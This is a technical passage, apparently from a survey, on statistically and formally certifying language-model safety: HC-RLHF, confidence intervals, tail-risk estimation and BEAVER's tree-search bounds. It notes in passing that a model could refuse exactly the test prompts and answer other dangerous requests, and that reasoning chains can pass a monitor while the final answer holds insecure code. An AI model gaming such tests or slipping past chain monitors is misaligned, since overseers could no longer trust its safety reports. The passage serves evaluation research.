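GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, gave almost the same ratings to answers selected with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. A judge that doesn't separate the two qualities would miss a trade-off between them. But the same result would be expected if selection mostly improved the learned cost and left the real harm unchanged. The scoring models are a poor check on that possibility, because they come from the research group behind the BeaverTails data, which also trained the cost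 model used for selection. Human ratings of the same answers would be a better test.

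## Certifying a trained model from held-out prompts

A developer can certify a trained model without knowing how close it is to any optimum. They draw prompts not used in training, record how harmful the model's answers are, and compute an upper limit on the harm over all prompts from the same source. The calculation works equally well for a model trained with a fixed penalty, a moving multiplier or no constraint at all.

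### Keeping some data out of training

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed building this kind of test into the learning algorithm. The user supplies data $D$, a function $g$ that is positive when a model behaves unacceptably, and a permitted failure probability $\delta$. If $a(D)$ is the model that the algorithm returns, the algorithm must satisfy

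$$\Pr\bigl(g(a(D))\le 0\bigr)\ge 1-\delta.$$

For a limit on average cost, $g$ is $J_C-d$. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

A Seldonian algorithm usually splits the data at random into two parts. It trains a candidate model on one part, using any method. It uses the other part, the safety data, to compute an upper bound on the candidate's true $g$ that holds with probability $1-\delta$. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

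In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the grades of 43,303 university students from their entrance exams. Standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% confidence.

The safety data must not influence the candidate model. If training could use 4,000 safety prompts, it could produce a model that refused exactly those prompts and answered every other dangerous request, yet looked perfectly safe in the test. Choosing the best of 50 checkpoints by their scores on the safety prompts is a milder form of the same mistake, because it favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. The test is valid only if the model's average cost on a random safety prompt equals its average cost in general, and this stops being true once the model depends on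 those prompts.

The definition counts "no solution found" as safe, but a developer who then falls back on the base model has no guarantee of that model's safety. In the Safe RLHF experiments, the base model gave harmful answers to more than half of the evaluation prompts.

### HC-RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues applied the scheme to language models in 2025 under the name HC-RLHF, short for high-confidence RLHF. A candidate that only just meets the cost limit in training would often fail the safety test, so they train under a stricter limit:

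$$\hat\mu+K\hat s\le d,\qquad K=\frac{4\,t_B}{\sqrt B}+\frac{2\,t_m}{\sqrt m}.$$

Here $\hat\mu$ and $\hat s$ are the mean and standard deviation of recent costs, $B$ is the batch size, $m$ is the number of safety prompts, and $t_k$ is the $1-\delta$ quantile of Student's t distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. The weights 4 and 2 were chosen by experiment. A multiplier that changes during training enforces this limit, as in Safe RLHF.

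The other published settings are $\delta=0.1$, $m=4{,}000$ and 32 answers per GPU on four GPUs. $K$ is then about 0.97 if $B$ is the number of answers on one GPU and 0.50 if it is the number on all four. The training target for average cost is therefore half to one standard deviation below the limit.

After training, the candidate answers the safety prompts. If their costs have mean $\bar c$ and standard deviation $s$, the upper bound on $g$ is

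$$U=\bar c-d+\frac{s\,t_m}{\sqrt m}.$$

With 4,000 prompts and $s=5$, the last term is about 0.10, so under a limit of 0, a candidate with a mean of −0.2 passes and one with a mean of −0.05 fails. The test requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations, so the training limit's margin is roughly 25 to 50 times as large.

According to the theorem, HC-RLHF returns a model over the limit with probability at most $\delta$. It returns such a model only if $U\le0$ while the true $g$ is positive. $U$ is then below $g$, which happens with probability at most $\delta$ if $U$ is a valid upper bound.

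As printed, the algorithm compares the bound on the average cost with 0 instead of $d$. With $d=-7$, it would return a model whose average cost is −1, even though that exceeds $d$. Subtracting $d$ from each cost, as in the formula above, corrects this.

The guarantee limits how often a run returns an unsafe model, but most of the returned models can still be unsafe. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 runs produce a candidate slightly over the limit and the other 50 produce a safe one. Up to 95 of the unsafe candidates can pass. If 95 do, and all the safe ones pass too, 95 of the 145 returned models are unsafe. The theorem still holds, because only 9.5% of the runs returned an unsafe model.

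The bound also assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is a good approximation for large samples unless rare, extreme costs dominate the average. Suppose one answer in 4,000 has a cost of 20 and all the others have a cost of −0.004. The true average is about 0.001, just over a limit of 0. A sample of 4,000 contains no extreme answer 37% of the time. Its standard deviation is then zero and the model wrongly passes, although the test should make this error at most 10% of the time.

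Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative. It needs no normality, but every cost must lie in a known range $[l,u]$, and the margin becomes

$$(u-l)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For costs between 0 and 1 and the same 4,000 prompts, this margin is 0.017. The t-test's margin would be 0.006 if the costs had a standard deviation of 0.3. For a certificate, the wider margin is worth accepting.

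A more basic problem is that the cost model's zero point is arbitrary, because HC-RLHF trains it on comparisons alone, without the safe and unsafe labels that Safe RLHF adds. Someone has to calibrate the cost against human labels before an average cost of at most 0 is evidence of safety.

In the main test of the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, with 1,000 resampled training examples each time and a limit of 0. None of the returned models exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. Every candidate also passed its safety test, so the experiment is better evidence for the cautious training than for the test, which never had the chance to reject a bad model.

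They also trained Llama-3.2-3B once at each of five limits, with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 for the safety test. HC-RLHF met all five limits, down to −12, while Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. Surprisingly, HC-RLHF was not less helpful despite being more cautious. On 100 prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged its answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's 55 times and less helpful 30 times. A stricter limit cannot raise the best achievable reward, so this gain probably comes from some other difference in training.

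### The Clopper–Pearson interval

When the oracle simply labels each answer harmful or harmless, there is an exact method that needs no normality assumption. Suppose $x$ of $n$ answers are harmful. The Clopper–Pearson interval runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, which solve

$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom nk p_L^k(1-p_L)^{n-k}=\frac\alpha2,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom nk p_U^k(1-p_U)^{n-k}=\frac\alpha2.$$

For $\alpha=0.05$, the lower limit is the failure rate at which the probability of $x$ or more failures is 1 in 40, and the upper limit is the rate at which $x$ or fewer failures have that same probability. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time.

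In the JailbreakBench test, human judges rated 91.5% of the 200 answers from CS-RLHF safe. The other 17 answers give a failure rate of 8.5%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 13%. Smaller tests are less precise. The best-of-ten test by Pandit and colleagues had 4 unsafe answers in 80, and its interval of 1.4% to 12.3% is too wide to show whether selection improved on single answers.

The interval for 17 failures in 200 applies beyond the benchmark only if the 200 prompts are independent random draws from the prompts the certificate covers. Benchmark designers choose prompts to cover many kinds of harm, so their mix differs from real traffic. The failure rate is probably far below 5% on ordinary traffic, and it could be far above 13% against a determined attacker.

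Test prompts can cover the right topics and still not be independent. If a team writes 20 prompts and paraphrases each one ten times, and the model treats every paraphrase alike, the test contains 20 independent prompts instead of 200. Collecting ten answers to each prompt doesn't give ten times as many independent samples either. The safest design is to draw a new random prompt for every answer and use the same weights and decoding settings as the product.

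### How many prompts a strict limit needs

A certificate needs only an upper limit on the failure rate, so the whole 5% error can go on that side. If $n$ independent prompts produce no failures, the 95% upper limit is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. (The two-sided interval puts 2.5% on each side, which raises the limit to about $3.7/n$.) HC-RLHF had no failures in 30 runs, which gives an upper limit of 9.5%, just under the permitted 10%. This limit assumes independent runs, but the HC-RLHF runs drew on the same data.

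The table shows how many prompts a test needs if the model makes no mistakes, and how many harmful answers the certified rate would still allow at a billion answers a day.

| Certified failure rate | Prompts needed, with no failures | Harmful answers allowed per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 1,000 |
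| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion | 1 |

A failure rate that seems low in testing can therefore still produce many harmful answers at scale. To certify an average of at most one harmful answer a day, the developer would need to test about three days' worth of traffic and find no failures.

To pass reliably, a model also needs a failure rate well below the certified limit. A model that fails once in 2,000 prompts is within the 1-in-1,000 limit, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 prompts without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true failure rate must be about 1 in 28,000. A larger test can allow some failures at the same 1-in-1,000 limit, with about 4,740 prompts allowing one and about 10,500 allowing five.

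The developer has to fix the number of prompts in advance, because adding prompts after each failure until the limit looks good enough gives an unsafe model extra chances to pass. Nazeri and colleagues plot the interval for one prompt as the samples accumulate. Its limits jump each time a harmful answer appears, so the result depends on when sampling stops.

At these sizes, people can't label every answer, so errors in an automatic judge matter. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a test of 3 million prompts produces about 3,000 false alarms, and even a perfect model appears to exceed a limit of 1 in a million. People can remove the false alarms by reviewing the flagged answers, but to find harmful answers that the judge missed, they also need to check a sample of those it accepted.

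### Estimating failures too rare to count

Researchers have tried to avoid these sample sizes by using the probabilities inside the model. A prompt that gets a harmless answer once may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always generated the most probable token, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% got at least one. Many of these requests get a harmful answer only a few times in 10,000, so the 74% is not a failure rate, but it shows that testing one answer per prompt can miss most of the requests that the model sometimes answers harmfully.

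To measure such small probabilities cheaply, they use importance sampling. They make a less safe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, a technique called steering, and sample answers from that version. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model is to write it. If $p$ is the original model, $q$ the steered one and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

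$$\hat P=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i).$$

Suppose the original model writes a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the steered model writes it half the time. Each appearance then has a weight of $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$. In 500 samples from the steered model, the answer appears about 250 times, so the estimate is $250\times0.0002/500=0.0001$, which matches the original model's true rate. If we drew the 500 samples from the original model instead, there would be about a 95% chance of never seeing the answer.

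The choice of steered model matters a lot. Strong steering produces harmful answers more often, but they may differ from the ones the original model writes. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original after the opening tokens. They tune these settings on a tenth of the requests. The estimates generally matched those from plain sampling, which used 10 to 20 times as many answers.

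The estimate is right on average, but any single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the original model also gives a second kind of harmful answer nine times in 10,000, and the steered model gives it only once in 100,000. A sample of 500 answers from the steered model will miss it 99.5% of the time. The estimate will then be 0.0001 when the truth is 0.001, and nothing in the sample will look unusual.

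One could guard against this by drawing a share $w$ of the answers from the unmodified model, but the guarantee would then depend mainly on those answers. Without further assumptions, no valid 95% upper limit from $k$ answers can go below about $3/(wk)$, which is no better than plain sampling. Importance sampling is good for finding problems, but it can't certify their absence with fewer answers than plain sampling.

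*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates across prompts instead. It estimates each test prompt's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour and studies how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. The paper finds that $-\log Q(n)$ follows a power law, so it shrinks by a constant factor for each tenfold increase in $n$. If one prompt in 100 reaches $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 reaches $10^{-4}$, then $-\log_{10} Q(n)$ falls by a third, from 6 to 4. Reducing it by a third for each further tenfold increase gives a forecast of about 0.002 for one prompt in 10,000 and 0.017 for one in 100,000.

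Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest test prompts and use it to predict the risk of the riskiest prompt in a much larger set. With 100 to 1,000 test prompts and up to 90,000 new ones, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time. A 95% upper bound can be too low at most 5% of the time, so these forecasts are not 95% upper bounds, and Jones and colleagues don't claim they are.

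Most of these experiments also used a proxy for harm, such as the probability that the model writes one fixed harmful sentence. The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Even if they do, 1,000 test prompts can't rule out a kind of request that makes up one prompt in 50,000 and gets a harmful response every time.

Angell and colleagues combined their estimates with a similar forecast. They had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Some rewrites changed the risk a lot. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 0.19. They then split the 7,725 rewrites at random, used 30% to forecast the risk on the rest, and found that the forecast was close. This is much easier than forecasting the risk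 for new topics, because a random split puts rewrites of nearly every request on both sides.

Nazeri and colleagues criticize both approaches for giving estimates without guarantees, and they are right when the goal is certification. A high estimate is still a good reason to delay a release, but a low one should only help a developer decide whether a large counting test is worth running.

### Testing one checkpoint after another

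Every guarantee so far assumes a single test. In practice, a developer who gets "no solution found" changes the training and tries again. Suppose each new checkpoint is slightly over the limit and has a 5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 checkpoints will pass. At the 10% failure rate that HC-RLHF permits, the chance exceeds 50% after seven attempts. Reusing the same prompts makes the results more alike, which usually lowers these figures, but the stated confidence still does not hold.

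The extra caution in HC-RLHF training doesn't solve this. Chittepu and colleagues add it because repeated evaluation on the *training* data makes a candidate look better than it is. The added caution raises the candidate's chance of passing the safety test but doesn't change the test.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. To keep an overall error of 5% across 20 checkpoints, each one must pass at 99.75% confidence. This only doubles the number of prompts needed to certify a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with no observed failures, from 2,995 to about 5,990 per checkpoint. If the number of tests isn't known in advance, the developer can allow an error of 2.5% for the first test and halve it for each later one. The tenth checkpoint then needs about 9,900 prompts.

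Using new prompts for every test doesn't remove the need for the Bonferroni correction, because each test still gives an unsafe model another chance to pass. New prompts are useful because the results of one test can influence the next checkpoint. If the developer learns only that a checkpoint failed, and stops at the first pass, the correction is enough even when the same prompts are reused. Every result before the first pass is "fail", so the developer could have planned the whole series of checkpoints in advance.

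If the developer sees exactly how many prompts each checkpoint failed, the next checkpoint can depend on that number, so a safe correction has to cover every checkpoint that any score could have led to. For three rounds at the 1-in-1,000 level, this raises the requirement from about 4,100 prompts to about 23,000. If the developer reads the failed prompts and trains on them, no correction of this kind is practical.

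A better arrangement uses two held-out sets. The developer can use a development set as often as necessary to compare checkpoints and study their failures. Someone outside the training team keeps the other set sealed, uses it to test only the checkpoint chosen for release, and reports only whether it passed. The certificate should state how many times anyone has used the sealed set, including for checkpoints that failed.

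## Computing guaranteed bounds on the answers to one prompt

A test on held-out prompts can always give the wrong result because of an unlucky sample. For a single prompt, a developer with the model's weights can remove that uncertainty. The model's token probabilities give the exact probability of any particular answer, so the developer can find enough of the likely answers, check whether each is safe, and bound the total probability of a safe answer.

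Fix the weights, the prompt $x$, the decoding settings, a limit on the length of the answer and a deterministic oracle. If $S$ is the set of complete responses that the oracle accepts, the quantity to bound is

$$P=\sum_{y\in S}\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

and the probability of a harmful answer is $1-P$. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if $P$ is below a threshold $\tau$ and safe otherwise. They set $\tau=0.9$, so a model can give harmful answers to a "safe" prompt up to one time in ten.

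### Searching the tree of possible answers

The possible answers form a tree that starts from the empty answer. Each branch adds one token, and a path ends at the end-of-response marker or at the length limit. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about $10^{83}$ sequences of 16 tokens and $10^{166}$ of 32, which is too many to check. But a small part of the tree often holds most of the probability.

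An earlier tool, described in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), used this fact by pruning the tree. It kept only the most likely tokens at each step and sent the remaining probability to a terminal state. Its results are exact for the pruned tree but not for the language model itself.

BEAVER, the method of Wadhwa and colleagues, maintains a list of unresolved sequences and repeatedly takes the most probable one. If that sequence is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once (a forward pass) to get the probability of every possible next token, and adds the extended sequences to the list. If it is complete, the oracle classifies it as safe or unsafe. The lower bound on $P$ is the total probability of the answers confirmed safe, and the upper bound is that total plus the probability of all unresolved sequences.

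Suppose a user asks for Ken's private email address, and the oracle rejects any answer that contains it. The whole address is one token in this example, which keeps the tree small.

| Step | Sequence | Probability | Action | Bounds on $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 1.00 | expand | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | "Sorry" | 0.60 | expand | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | "Sorry", end | 0.54 | safe | 0.54 to 1 |
| 4 | Ken's address | 0.20 | expand | 0.54 to 1 |
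| 5 | Ken's address, end | 0.12 | harmful | 0.54 to 0.88 |
| 6 | "No" | 0.10 | expand | 0.54 to 0.88 |
| 7 | "No", end | 0.09 | safe | 0.63 to 0.88 |

The search has now confirmed 0.63 of the probability as safe and 0.12 as harmful. The other 0.25 belongs to many unresolved sequences, none with a probability above 0.05. The probability of a safe answer therefore lies between 0.63 and 0.88. Since 0.88 is below the threshold of 0.9, the prompt is certainly risky. With a threshold of 0.6, the same bounds would certify the prompt as safe, and with a threshold of 0.8, they would not determine whether it is safe or risky.

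### Why the bounds are sound

Every complete answer either has a verdict already or begins with exactly one of the unresolved sequences. Because the length limit ensures that generation ends, the probabilities of all the possible completions of an unfinished sequence add up to the probability of the sequence itself. The unresolved sequences in the example can therefore add between 0 and 0.25 to the safe total. Expanding a sequence divides its probability among longer ones, so the bounds stay the same. Classifying an answer moves one of the bounds inwards. The bounds on $P$ are valid at every step, so a developer can stop the search at any point.

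In practice, BEAVER drops the least likely of the 150,000 tokens that could extend each sequence and counts their probability as unresolved. This keeps the bounds sound but limits how tight they can get. On the average secure-code prompt in the experiments, this pruning alone left 2.4% of the probability unresolved, so the lower bound for such a prompt could never reach 0.99 with the same settings.

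If nothing written later can undo a violation, BEAVER can speed up the search by marking a whole branch as harmful as soon as the violation appears. In the example, it could reject everything that starts with Ken's address, which would lower the upper bound to 0.80. This shortcut is safe by definition for toxicity, because the oracle rejects an answer if any beginning of it scores as toxic. For insecure code, Wadhwa and colleagues assume that a match with one of their rules persists however the code continues. The secure-code certificates depend on this assumption, because the upper bound could be too low if later code could remove a match.

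The verdicts are also sensitive to small numerical differences. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated runs with equivalent settings, between 3 and 6 of 300 verdicts changed because the server returned slightly different token probabilities. A change from "open" to "risky" needn't mean that either run was wrong, but a certificate should leave a small margin between the bound and the threshold.

### What the optimality theorem covers

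Wadhwa and colleagues measure compute in forward passes. They define verification to a tolerance $\varepsilon$ as resolving every sequence, finished or unfinished, whose probability is above $\varepsilon$. They prove that always expanding the most probable sequence reaches the tolerance in the fewest passes among all methods that start from an empty tree and expand one sequence per pass.

The proof uses the fact that adding a token never makes a sequence more probable, so if a sequence has probability above $\varepsilon$, so does every prefix of it. Any method has to expand all the unfinished sequences with probability above $\varepsilon$, and the most-probable-first rule expands only those before it stops. Different sequences of the same length are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities sum to at most 1, and fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ of them can have probability above $\varepsilon$.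 With 32 tokens and a tolerance of 0.001, the rule therefore needs at most 32,000 forward passes.

The theorem doesn't guarantee the fastest verdict. In the example, a search that expanded Ken's address immediately after the empty answer would have certified the prompt as risky in two forward passes, but BEAVER needed three.

A small tolerance doesn't guarantee a small gap between the bounds either, because thousands of sequences with probabilities below 0.001 can have a large total probability. The table shows the results on the secure-code prompts for Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five open models in the experiments.

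| Tolerance | Mean forward passes | Mean gap | Open prompts (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.39 | 176 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.25 | 143 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.15 | 99 |

Each tenfold reduction in the tolerance requires about five times as many forward passes and narrows the gap between the bounds by a little over a third. If both trends continued, reaching a gap of 0.01 would take about 80 million passes per prompt. A reader of a certificate should therefore ask for the bounds rather than the tolerance.

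### What the experiments found

Wadhwa and colleagues verified five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Every prompt combines an ordinary request with a system prompt written to encourage a bad answer.

- For privacy, the prompt gives five names with email addresses from the Enron corpus and asks for the address of a sixth person. The limit is 16 tokens. The oracle reads only the answer, so repeating one of the five example addresses would also count as a leak if it is on the oracle's list.
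- For secure code, the model continues a C or C++ file that stops just before a line known to be insecure. The limit is 32 tokens, and the oracle looks for insecure patterns.
- For toxicity, the model finishes a provocative sentence in at most 32 tokens, and the oracle is a toxicity classifier called Detoxify with a cut-off of 0.5.

The table gives the verdicts for Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-12B.

| Model | Task | Risky | Safe | Open | Mean forward passes |
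|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Privacy | 153 | 147 | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B | Secure code | 103 | 54 | 143 | 1,131 |
| Qwen3-4B | Toxicity | 54 | 142 | 104 | 560 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Privacy | 145 | 151 | 4 | 17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Secure code | 117 | 59 | 124 | 1,085 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Toxicity | 281 | 1 | 18 | 595 |

Email addresses are short and usually only a few candidates are likely, so BEAVER settled nearly all the privacy prompts within about 20 passes. Code and free text can continue in many more ways, and on those tasks BEAVER left between 6% and 48% of these two models' prompts unsettled. Qwen3-4B is much less toxic than Gemma-3-12B but nearly as likely to write insecure code.

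Each prompt took about two minutes for code or toxicity and 3.5 seconds for privacy, with 32 prompts running at once on one H100 graphics processor. A full set of 300 took less than 25 minutes. The 70-billion-parameter model needed two processors. On toxicity, the classifier accounted for 73% of the running time. Using a large language model as the oracle would probably make verification much slower.

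### How much better than sampling

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a sampler that also gives sound bounds. The sampler draws complete answers, looks up the exact probability of each new one, and adds that probability to the safe or the harmful total. Over the five models, BEAVER certified as risky 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts as the sampler did. For secure code, the ratio was only 1.2. On privacy, the two methods gave almost identical results, although the sampler used 13 times as many forward passes.

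Much of the 7.6-fold gain probably comes from BEAVER's shortcut of counting an entire branch as harmful once its beginning is toxic. The sampler, as described, counts only the one complete answer it drew. In another experiment that supports this explanation, Wadhwa and colleagues kept the tree and the shortcut but replaced the most-probable-first rule with a random choice weighted by probability. On Gemma-3-12B, this version certified 283 toxicity prompts as risky, compared with 281 for BEAVER and 52 for the sampler. It needed 2.4 times as many passes as BEAVER, so the search order saves time but doesn't produce the extra certificates.

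Ordinary statistical sampling would also work well on these prompts. For Gemma-3-12B, toxic answers have at least 68% of the probability on the average prompt, so ten sampled answers to such a prompt would include about seven toxic ones. If the true rate were only 10%, seven or more would occur about once in 110,000 attempts. Sampling ten answers of 32 tokens takes at most 320 forward passes, while BEAVER used 595.

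Sampling also works well when harmful answers are rare. If 29 sampled answers in a row are harmless, we can be 95% confident that the prompt is safe at a threshold of 0.9. This takes at most 928 passes, fewer than BEAVER used on the average secure-code prompt, and BEAVER still left many prompts undecided.

BEAVER's main advantage is that its bounds have no failure rate. A developer can verify successive checkpoints on the same prompt without correcting for repeated tests, because a sound bound stays correct however many attempts are made. This is worth the extra compute when a claim must hold after many attempts or withstand an adversarial reader. For a routine check, counting sampled answers takes less compute.

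### From one prompt to a distribution of prompts

Verdicts on single prompts can support a claim about many prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues built a large set of adversarial contexts for each task by randomly inserting sentences that pressure the model, such as an instruction not to refuse, into descriptions of a persona. For the privacy task, they combined each of 50 requests with 200 contexts to make 10,000 prompts. They drew 300 of these at random, counted how many BEAVER certified as risky, and calculated a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the proportion certified as risky.

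For each of the five models, at least 42% of the privacy prompts are risky (with 95% confidence), meaning that the model responds with an address from the oracle's list more than 10% of the time. The paper's introduction gives this figure for all three tasks, but it holds only for privacy. The lowest figures for any model are 27% for secure code and 14% for toxicity.

Open prompts count as not risky here, so only the lower end of the interval bounds the true share. For an upper limit, a developer can count every prompt that BEAVER did not certify as safe. Qwen3-4B had 158 such prompts on toxicity, which puts the true risky share at no more than about 58%. Together, the two limits imply that between 14% and 58% of these contexts are risky, with 95% confidence. Most of the width of this range comes from the 104 open prompts, so drawing more prompts would barely narrow it.

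This is a stronger claim than a held-out test with one answer per prompt can support, because it distinguishes two situations that the test can't. A harm rate of 10% on the test could mean that every prompt gets a harmful answer one time in ten, or that a tenth of the prompts always get one. But the claim covers only the invented contexts, and an attacker who adapts to the model won't draw from them at random.

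### Checking whether answers follow their reasoning

A reasoning model writes out a chain of reasoning before its answer, and people often judge the model's safety by reading that chain. Wadhwa and colleagues tested this practice on two such models. They sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task, then used BEAVER to bound the answers that could follow each chain.

On toxicity, the answers mostly followed the decision to refuse when the reasoning chain contained one. After such chains, BEAVER certified the answer as risky in 6 of 103 cases for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and in 9 of 301 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. On secure code, when the draft code in the chain had passed the oracle, BEAVER certified the answer as risky in 11 of 49 cases for the DeepSeek model and in 80 of 164 for the Qwen3 model.

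In the secure-code cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft in the chain stopped before the insecure line, which the answer then included. The drafts passed only because they were unfinished. A monitor that reads the chain would still miss the problem, but these results are not evidence of deception.

BEAVER is poor at certifying refusals as safe. After the 301 refusing chains from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, it certified only one answer. A model can phrase a refusal in thousands of ways, each too improbable for BEAVER to resolve, so even a model that always refuses may never get a certificate.

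### Searching only for harm

Nazeri and colleagues compute only a lower bound on the probability of harm, by finding harmful branches of the tree and adding up their probabilities. Harm may be so rare that searching the most probable branches first would take far too long to find it, so they use the model's internal activations to decide where to look.

They first collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model. Subtracting the average activation on the harmless answers from the average on the harmful ones gives a direction $v$ that points towards harm. Each unfinished sequence $y$ then gets the score

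$$f(y)=\left(\frac{b}{|y|}+\sum_{l}\cos\bigl(v,\,h_l(y)\bigr)\right)\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $h_l(y)$ is the activation at layer $l$, $|y|$ is the length, and the constant $b$ keeps short sequences in play when they don't yet look harmful. The search expands the sequence with the highest score. When the oracle flags a sequence, the search adds its probability to the bound and leaves that branch. Half the compute goes on this search and the other half on extending the most promising sequences with their likeliest tokens.

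The activations only guide the search. The probabilities come from the model being certified, and the harmful branches don't overlap, so the sum of their probabilities can't exceed the true probability of harm. A badly chosen direction wastes compute and gives a smaller lower bound, but the bound is still valid. By contrast, a poor choice of steering in the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues can make the estimate badly wrong.

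The bounds are sound only if the oracle labels every continuation of a harmful beginning as harmful, as a list of banned words does. The search must also count each branch only once. The printed pseudocode for the second half of the search doesn't remove a branch after counting it, so a literal implementation could add the same probability repeatedly and report a bound that is too high.

Nazeri and colleagues gave the search and plain sampling 1,000 tokens each and limited answers to 128 tokens. The table shows four of their experiments at temperature 1, with decoding restricted to the ten most likely tokens at each step. The bounds apply only to these decoding settings.

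| Model and request | 95% interval from sampling | Lower bound from the search |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive | 0 to 0.26 | $2.3\times10^{-14}$ |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ingredients of an explosive | 0 to 0.052 | $4.3\times10^{-7}$ |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ways to rob a bank | 0.024 to 0.21 | $4.2\times10^{-9}$ |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tools for breaking into Wi-Fi | 0.006 to 0.16 | $5.2\times10^{-16}$ |

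For the two explosives requests, sampling found no harmful answers, but the search proved that some exist. Each one is an example to train the model against. In one experiment, the search found an odd opening token, "IAA", that was always among the ten most likely and led to harmful answers whenever the model chose it.

The bounds are very weak measurements of risk. On the bank-robbery request, the lower limit from sampling is nearly six million times higher than the proven bound, though it holds only with 95% confidence. A search limited to 1,000 tokens can cover only a few of the many ways to phrase a harmful answer. A proven harm probability of $2.3\times10^{-14}$, or about one answer in 40 trillion, would rarely affect a decision about release.

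A lower bound on harm can show that a prompt is dangerous but never that it is safe. In the example with Ken's address, finding the harmful 0.12 is enough to certify the prompt as risky. But if a search finds only $4.2\times10^{-9}$, the true probability of harm could be $4.2\times10^{-9}$ or 0.9, because the rest may lie in branches the search didn't explore. Certifying safety requires confirming that at least 90% of the probability is safe, and finding harmful answers doesn't help with that.

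Wadhwa and colleagues ran their own implementation of this search on 50 prompts per task, with the same compute budget as BEAVER. On Gemma-3-12B, the search certified 20 toxicity prompts as risky, compared with 47 for BEAVER, and 13 secure-code prompts, compared with 18. This test suits BEAVER because a prompt is certified as risky only if the method finds harmful outputs with a combined probability above 10%, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer harm.

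### What limits these methods

Both methods need the probability of every token, so they work for open-weight models and for developers checking their own models. A customer who only receives text from a company's server can't run them.

The main results hold only for temperature 1, but BEAVER can also verify other decoding settings, usually with less computation. With a temperature of 0.7 and sampling limited to the most likely tokens, the number of undecided secure-code prompts for Qwen3-4B fell from 144 to 9, and the average number of passes fell from 1,134 to 305. Nearly all the newly decided prompts were safe, and the number of risky ones was almost unchanged. Users of open-weight models can choose any temperature, so for them temperature 1 is a reasonable default but not a worst case.

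Any mistake the oracle makes also affects the bounds. In an earlier set of runs, Wadhwa and colleagues raised the toxicity cut-off from 0.4 to 0.8, and the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 243 to 201 out of 318. All of these verdicts were sound for the cut-off used. Nazeri and colleagues use banned-word lists, which are cruder. One list flags any answer that names Scapy, a Python package with many legitimate uses in networking.

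The most serious limit is the number of plausible answers. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure it with a branching factor $B$, the effective number of choices per token. If $H$ is the entropy of the whole answer, which measures how unpredictable it is, and $N$ is its length, then

$$B=e^{H/N},$$

and the effective number of answers is $B^N$. Safety training helps, because it makes models more predictable. Yang and colleagues found that it typically cuts $B$ by a factor of two to five, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer.

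Even so, the number of effective answers grows quickly with length. At $B=1.2$, there are about 340 effective answers of 32 tokens but $6\times10^{23}$ of 300 tokens. $B$ often falls as an answer goes on, which slows the growth but does not stop it. At $B=1.05$, there would still be more than two million effective answers of 300 tokens.

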